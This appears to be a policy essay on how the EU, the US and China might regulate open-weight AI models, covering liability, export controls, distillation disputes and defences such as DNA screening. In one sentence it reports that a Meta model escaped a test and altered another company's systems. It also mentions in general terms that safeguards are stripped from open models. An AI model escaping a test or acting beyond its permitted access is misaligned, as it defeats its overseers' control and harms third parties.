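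The EU's AI Act gives more specific duties to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These organisations must follow the system's instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. A company that uses a self-hosted model for ordinary programming has none of these duties, though an employee could use the model to write ransomware.

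In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue over defective AI systems, much as they can sue over defective cars. The developer would usually be liable, but a deployer could be too if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. That could include a firm that stripped a model's safeguards and then harmed someone with it. The bill has not become law, and even if it did, victims could not use it against a hacker whom nobody can identify.

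Gomes also wants commercial distributors of open-weight models to be liable for foreseeable harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves in this direction by treating software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hospital that lost its records to ransomware could not use it to sue the distributor of the model used to write the ransomware.

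### How the EU AI Act treats open weights

The AI Act also generally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open licence don't have to write the documentation, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

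The exemption covers fewer models than people usually call "open". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict use or require large companies to get permission. Llama 4's licence does both, so Meta can't rely on the exemption for that model.

The documentation exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can designate others. The exemption makes sense because outsiders can examine an open model, but examining it doesn't make it safe, and the developer can't take it back if they find something alarming.

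Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They must also test their models against attacks, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for open models because compliance may be harder to secure after release. The Act does not explicitly require testers to train away a model's refusals first, as OpenAI did, but the Commission can learn little about an open model from a test that leaves them in place.

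The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the European Commission finds a serious danger in an open model a month after its release, it can make the developer delete its download page, stop offering the model in the EU and publish a safer version. National authorities might also use the EU's rules for online platforms to have copies removed from sites like Hugging Face. But a recall would require the developer to retrieve or disable the copies people have already downloaded, which it cannot do. A Chinese developer with no business in Europe might also not pay a fine.

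These rules mostly don't cover people who strip safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that. The Act is therefore most useful before release, when only the developer has the weights and a developer with European customers has a reason to comply.

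### Where export controls can work

American export law has the same timing problem. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Existing rules and proposals suggest where those chokepoints might be.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can keep them secret on its own machines. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of closed models under export control for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sorted countries into three tiers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, but the legal powers behind it remained, and the Commerce Department used them for the June 2026 order.

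Most of this power ends when a developer publishes a model's weights. The 2025 rule did not cover already published weights, and freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each release of a better open model would have reduced the range of models the government controlled. The practical reason for leaving open models out is that nobody can contain their distribution, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

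The US government could try to require American developers to get a licence before they publish model weights. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. Even if the courts upheld a licence requirement, it couldn't stop foreign developers such as Moonshot, in Beijing, from publishing weights.

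According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), sanctions on a Chinese developer would not stop Americans from downloading its models. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to a listed company and does not cover downloads of its models. The president has emergency powers over foreign trade, but the law granting them exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

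The remaining checks apply to what a developer needs to build the next model. Customs officers can at least look for chips, which are physical goods, and providers of American models can watch for distillation because they supply access as a service. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout argues that an API's owner can see the payments, proxies and query patterns long before a regulator can.

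Stout is probably right that the API is the best place to stop distillation, but stopping it only slows the production of new open models. Anyone who has already downloaded Kimi K3, including a criminal, can keep using it even if Moonshot can't get more chips.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. An American restriction on powerful open weights would therefore apply mostly to Chinese models.

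The dispute became urgent in July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He also accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Stout recounts that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to stealing American intellectual property. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

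American companies objected to a ban on Chinese open-weight models before anyone had proposed one in detail. On the same day as Kratsios's accusation, the Little Tech Association published a letter in which 179 start-ups warned that a ban would put many companies out of business. Nearly half the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open weights, according to 虎嗅网's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026).

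Two days later, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, published a letter of their own. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control them after release and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

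Nvidia and Microsoft make a good argument, though neither is neutral, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out machines. The June shutdown was the kind of failure they described. In July, Hugging Face showed the value of an open model to a defender when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding AI agents. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

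Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a ban on Chinese models but proposes mandatory safety testing for all models (MacCarthy, 2026, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*). The US government had started a voluntary review of advanced models that apparently left out open ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls this short-sighted, using Meta as an example. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test and altered another company's systems, and the company's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 is hardly a reason to test that version less.

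MacCarthy would ban any model that failed its tests. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that attackers need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can reach both. A ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary people seldom go. Offshore hosts would remain a gap, which MacCarthy hopes to close through cooperation with China.

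This answer is fairly convincing for a very large model that few people have downloaded, but much weaker for one that has been out for weeks or runs on a single machine. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. A ban on GLM-5.3 today would only affect how easily the most capable hackers could use the model. It would take the model away from law-abiding security teams, and the start-ups' lawyers would make them switch even though their copies still worked.

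MacCarthy's proposal would be better if American download sites and cloud companies carried a powerful new model only after it had passed independent tests. Moonshot gives its weights away, so Washington can't threaten it with lost sales of them, but Moonshot wants foreigners to use its models and would lose many users if those companies didn't carry them. Anthropic also supports mandatory tests for sufficiently powerful open models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The law firm finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies. Regulators could reduce that danger by testing only the few most capable models and doing it quickly.

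By mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes a narrower response: bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. A purchasing ban makes sense for a defence ministry worried about what a Chinese developer trained into a model. It has almost no effect on misuse, because criminals aren't government suppliers and so aren't bound by it.

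In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Uren mentions reports that China is considering export limits on new open models. Under such limits, a foreign ministry that relies on Kimi could keep its current copy but might never get the next version.

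### Defences at the point of harm

A software patch protects against attackers whichever AI model they use, and so does a DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order. Özcan and colleagues therefore want society to prepare for misuse as well as make open models safer. These defences don't require access to prompts, so customers who host their own models keep their privacy.

Time is the main constraint. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Defenders with early access to a new closed model therefore have roughly that long to fix flaws. In July the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, which people had probably found with AI.

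Disclosing a flaw also helps attackers until everyone has installed the patch. A cloud company can update its servers in days, while a hospital may have equipment nobody has updated for years. If an open model can turn a published patch into an exploit overnight, organisations that patch slowly will be worse off than before.

Many attacks also need no software flaw. In July 2026 a hacker used valid credentials to wipe Romania's entire land registry after an extortion attempt failed. The hacker also destroyed the backups, and the property market came to a standstill. There is no sign that AI was involved, but a model could help with every stage of such an attack. Patches would not have limited the damage, but offline backups and better login checks would have.

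DNA suppliers have an easier job in one respect, because customers have to send them the sequence they need to inspect. Someone building a virus from scratch usually orders pieces of its DNA from a company. Many large suppliers compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the buyer is a real laboratory. These checks work the same way whether the buyer got help from Claude, an open model with its safeguards removed, or a textbook.

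DNA suppliers also have to keep their screening up to date. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI protein-design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After the software makers issued patches, their programs detected about 97% of the altered toxins most likely to work. Some suppliers don't screen at all, and a laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser may not need a supplier. Even so, a government worried about the biological risks of open models could do a great deal of good by making screening compulsory, with little effect on anyone who wants to host a model.

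### Can these checks replace the provider?

The thief who attacked a logistics firm with an insurer's stolen API key could instead download a version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards and run it on rented machines. Hugging Face would see one download among many, and the cloud company would see a new customer with a valid card. The insurer wouldn't be involved. The attack would go on much as before, and the only other party with any evidence would be the logistics firm, which may notice thousands of failed logins.

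If the targeted firm notices the attack, it can block it and perhaps trace it to the cloud company, which can end the attacker's rental. The police might then get the customer's details. These steps are useful, but they depend on the victim noticing the attack. A model provider that could see the attacker's conversations might have warned the firm sooner and noticed the same person attacking someone else.

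Cloud companies can take over checking identities and revoking access for rented machines, and employers can screen their own staff's requests. Even combined, these checks don't let anyone link an attacker's requests across machines that belong to different companies, because nobody has all the records. Governments could require every cloud company to inspect what its customers' models are doing, but customers would then lose the confidentiality that made them leave the provider's API, and attackers could still buy their own machines.

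A bank or ministry that hosts a model for ordinary work loses much less by doing without a provider's API monitoring. Its own logs cover the employees who might misuse the model, and a well-run security team may spot a thief sooner than a distant provider would. The checks work worst when the organisation itself is the attacker. A ministry that wants to break into journalists' phones can buy its own chips, license model weights privately and classify its logs. The journalists would then depend mainly on the phone's maker finding the security flaw first.
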